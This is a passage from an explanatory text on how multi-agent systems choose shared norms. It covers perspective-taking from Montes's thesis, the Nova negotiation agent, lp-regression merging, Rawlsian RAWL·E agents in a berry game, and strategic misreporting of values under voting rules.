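which means when w is above 0.75. Her silence shows only that w is no higher than that, so a worker who gives security 70% of the weight looks the same as one who gives it none. An observer who didn't know about the shunning, and thought that reporting cost only 0.2 on comfort, would wrongly conclude that w is at most 0.17. The 2026 model can include the penalties for breaking a norm among the effects of an action, but whoever builds the model has to know about them. Choices that the norm can't reach, such as whether she uses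 an anonymous box, would reveal more about her values.

### Judging a norm from someone else's viewpoint

Montes's thesis describes an agent that uses its estimate of another agent's values to judge a norm as the other would. Psychologists call this kind of ability theory of mind. The agent works as follows:

1. It predicts the norm's outcomes with the software that turns written rules into games.
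2. For each outcome, it sets its own beliefs aside and adopts the beliefs that it attributes to the other agent.
3. It scores the outcome with the value function that it attributes to the other agent.
4. It restores its own beliefs and moves on to the next outcome.

The norm's alignment from viewpoint P is then the usual probability-weighted sum of these scores:

Algn(N, v, P) = Σ p(z) × f(z, v, P),

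where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and f is the value function for v as seen from P. The agent can also switch viewpoints repeatedly, for example to estimate what Bob thinks Carol would make of the norm.

The thesis applies this to Ostrom's game of two fishers and two fishing spots, worth 10 and 5. Alice compares having no rule, a rule that the first to arrive keeps the spot, and a rule that lets her announce a spot in advance. She measures equality by the Gini index and achievement by her own earnings. She believes that Bob measures equality by the ratio of the lower income to the higher one, and achievement by how far he is ahead of her. Each cell gives Alice's own score, followed by her estimate of Bob's:

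| Value | No rule | First to arrive | Alice announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| power (winning fights and races) | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| benevolence (no fights or races) | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| conformity (an announcer keeps their word) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
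| total | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

Under the announcement rule, Alice earns 10 and Bob earns 5. This is fairly equal by her measure and neutral by his. (The stated formula gives 0.67 for these earnings, not 0.84, but the announcement rule has by far the highest total for Alice with either figure.) She concludes that the rule suits her best and that Bob would also prefer it to the alternatives, so she proposes it.

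Her conclusion about Bob depends on all five values mattering equally to him. If achievement counted twice as much as each of the others, his totals would be −0.48 with no rule, −0.54 with the first-to-arrive rule and −0.74 with the announcement rule, so he would prefer no rule. Alice could then offer to choose the announcer at random each day. Bob would be ahead of her as often as behind, which would raise his average achievement from −0.87 to 0 and his total to at least 1. Her own total would fall to about 3.1, still far more than she gets from the other rules.

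When the agent switches viewpoints, it changes only the beliefs and the value function. It keeps its own forecast of how people will behave; according to the thesis, replacing this too would require much more information. Two workers in the plant could both value security and still disagree about the duty to report because only one expects the shunning to stop, and Alice's method would miss this kind of disagreement.

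### Three ways to choose and three different norms

Knowing how each agent scores the possible norms doesn't settle which one the group should adopt. Suppose the plant's day, evening and night shifts each have an agent, and the three must decide who checks the machine guards. They could stop the machines for an inspection during the evening shift, which would take working time from that shift and give the night shift freshly checked machines. Each shift could instead check its own machines, or the night shift could do all the checking.

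| Norm | Day | Evening | Night | Total | Lowest score | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspection in the evening | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1 |
| each shift checks its own machines | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| night shift checks everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 2 |

The evening inspection has the highest total score, separate checks have the highest minimum score, and a majority votes to give all the work to the night shift. This resembles the problem of one agent combining several values, but here the people with the low score may have good reason to refuse the norm.

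Adding up the scores also assumes that 0.3 for one shift is worth as much as 0.3 for another. An agent that used more extreme numbers would have more influence on the total. A vote avoids this problem by ignoring how strongly anyone feels, which is also why it favours the norm the night shift hates.

### Negotiation

The agents could bargain instead of applying a formula. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) treats writing a system's norms as a negotiation in which each side's requirements are expressed as values, such as patient safety, privacy and national security. Its agent uses revision rules to change the proposed norms so that they promote the agent's values. In an experiment, people negotiated against this agent and against a baseline strategy. The agent reached better agreements faster than the baseline did, and in some settings people found it much more collaborative and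 transparent.

These results concern the quality of the bargaining, but whether an agreement is fair also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the night shift already does all the checking, the other two shifts score 0.6 each and would lose by accepting either alternative, so negotiation changes nothing. If nobody checks the guards now and every shift scores −0.2, the night shift can refuse to do all the work, and both other norms would leave every shift better off. Montes's thesis likewise notes that the agreed norms may favour some agents over others, depending on how the negotiation is set up and how much power each agent has.

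### Merging value systems

A group can also merge its members' values into a single set of weights and use these to score every norm. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* describes earlier work that does this with lp-regression, which can be adjusted to favour anything from the greatest total utility to the greatest fairness. In simplified form, the method looks for the weight c that minimises

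Σ |wᵢ − c|ᵖ,

where wᵢ is person i's weight for a value and p is a number that the designer chooses.

In the train example, the choice of p greatly affects the result. The three groups give comfort weights of about 0.92, 0.26 and 0.06. With p = 1, the result is the middle traveller's weight, 0.92, because the comfort group is a majority. With p = 2, it is the average across travellers, 0.69. As p grows without limit, the method minimises the largest disagreement and gives 0.49, halfway between the extremes, however few people are in the price group.

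None of these numbers describes the travellers in the price group well, so the 2025 method keeps several value systems instead of one. Separate value systems work for choices that can differ between travellers, such as which train to recommend, but a norm that binds all travellers still requires a single decision.

### Protecting the worst-off

Maximin, which computer scientists take from Rawls, is the principle of choosing whatever makes the lowest score as high as possible. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built it into agents that learn norms by trial and error. They did so because maximising the total may treat a minority unfairly for the greater good, and because agents that learn norms from existing behaviour may copy bad ones, as a robot in the packing plant might copy the silence.

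In Woodgate and colleagues' simulation, RAWL·E agents collect berries on a grid. They can eat a berry or throw it to another agent, and an agent dies if its health runs out. Each agent can observe every other agent's well-being, measured by how many days its health and stored berries will last. After each action, the agent rewards itself with 0.4 if the lowest well-being in the group has risen, and penalises itself by 0.4 if it could have raised it and did not. The researchers compare the reward to happiness at helping and the penalty to guilt at failing to help. To keep the comparison with ordinary learning agents fair, they reduced the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8. Both kinds of agent earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

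A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it. The RAWL·E agents relied more on norms of giving, such as throwing a berry when one is healthy and has some to spare while a neighbour is badly off. In one scenario, four agents each had a plot of land, and some plots grew more berries than others. The averages over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps were:

| Result | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
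|---|---|---|
| lowest well-being in the group | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| berries eaten in total | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| steps until the run ended | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in well-being are statistically significant. The lowest and total numbers of berries eaten don't differ significantly, and the gain in survival is tiny. In another scenario, where tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short ones only those on the ground, the differences were in the same direction but smaller. The printed health settings can't be quite right, since they would let an agent survive for 500 steps without eating. The code is public, so others can check which settings the runs used.

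The agents were trained to raise the lowest well-being, so it isn't surprising that they did. The total also rose, which is more interesting. This won't always happen. In the example of the three shifts, choosing the option with the highest minimum lowers the total from 1.4 to 0.9. Woodgate and colleagues didn't compare their agents with agents trained to maximise the total, so the experiment can't show which principle works better.

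The berry game also leaves out the disagreement that makes shared norms difficult, because every agent's well-being is the number of days it has left, and all the agents can see that number. Agents with different values would first have to agree on how to measure who is worst off. In the fishery, for example, Alice and Bob disagree about how unequal earnings of 10 and 5 are.

Maximin is a moral principle that some members of a group may reject. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that designing a system around one moral doctrine may impose it on people who disagree with it. She reports that agents combining several principles produced fairer and more sustainable societies in a berry game than agents with only one. Combining principles makes the result less dependent on any single doctrine, but a designer still chooses the principles and how to combine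 them.

### Agents that misstate their values

All of these methods give an agent a reason to misreport its scores. Suppose the evening shift's agent claims a score of −1 for the inspection, −1 for separate checks and +1 for leaving everything to the night shift. The totals become 0.4, −0.4 and 0.8, so the night shift gets all the work and the evening shift actually scores 0.6 instead of 0. The same lie works under maximin, which is meant to protect the worst-off. The lowest scores become −1, −1 and −0.8, so maximin selects the norm that harms the night shift most.

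This is a general problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any voting rule that does not use chance and has three or more possible winners will sometimes reward a voter for lying, unless one voter always decides. For choices based on the total score, economists have a partial remedy: charge each agent for the loss that its stated scores cause the others. Without the evening agent, the other two would choose the inspection and score 1.4 between them. If the evening agent's lie lowers their total to −0.2, it has to pay the difference of 1.6 for a norm that is worth only 0.6 to it, so it does better by being honest. But this requires a currency in which the agents can pay for lost security or comfort, and few people would want votes on safety rules to work that way.

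An agent could also ignore what others claim to value and infer their values from their behaviour. This makes lying harder, because the evening shift would have to act for months as if it hated inspections. But it also brings back the problem that existing norms distort behaviour.

### Majorities and people without an agent

A majority can impose a harmful norm even when everyone votes honestly. The comfort group makes up two thirds of the train travellers, so if the groups voted on whether to raise fares to pay for more frequent trains, the price group might lose every time. Agents can limit this risk by requiring unanimity, by choosing the norm under which the worst-off member does best, or by excluding some norms before the vote, such as those that permit punishing people known to be innocent. Unanimity gives every member a veto, so those who benefit from a bad norm already in force can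 block its removal.

None of these protections helps people whom no agent represents. Suppose cleaners work in the plant at weekends and have no agent. They would score −0.6 if each shift checked its own machines, because no shift works at weekends, and 0.2 with the evening inspection. Maximin ignores these scores and selects separate checks, which leave the cleaners at risk. Counting the cleaners would lower the minimum for separate checks to −0.6, and maximin would select the inspection instead.

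A perspective-switching agent could estimate the cleaners' scores and include them, much as the robot taxi uses stored models of its stakeholders, but nobody would be there to correct a bad estimate. Woodgate proposes involving the people affected by a system in its design, which would at least let the cleaners describe their own situation. She also wants researchers to study cases where many agents affect one person. Each worker who leaves a guard for somebody else to check adds only a little to a cleaner's risk, so an agent that considered one worker at a time might find nothing to object to.

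Even if everyone present has a say, a worker hired in June is bound by a norm that others agreed on in May. Ajmeri and colleagues propose keeping norms and values aligned by refining the norms and influencing the members' values. Influencing values needs more care than rewriting a norm. If the other shifts persuaded the night shift that checking every machine was an honour, the night shift's score would rise from −0.8 and the conflict would disappear, but the night shift would still be doing all the work.
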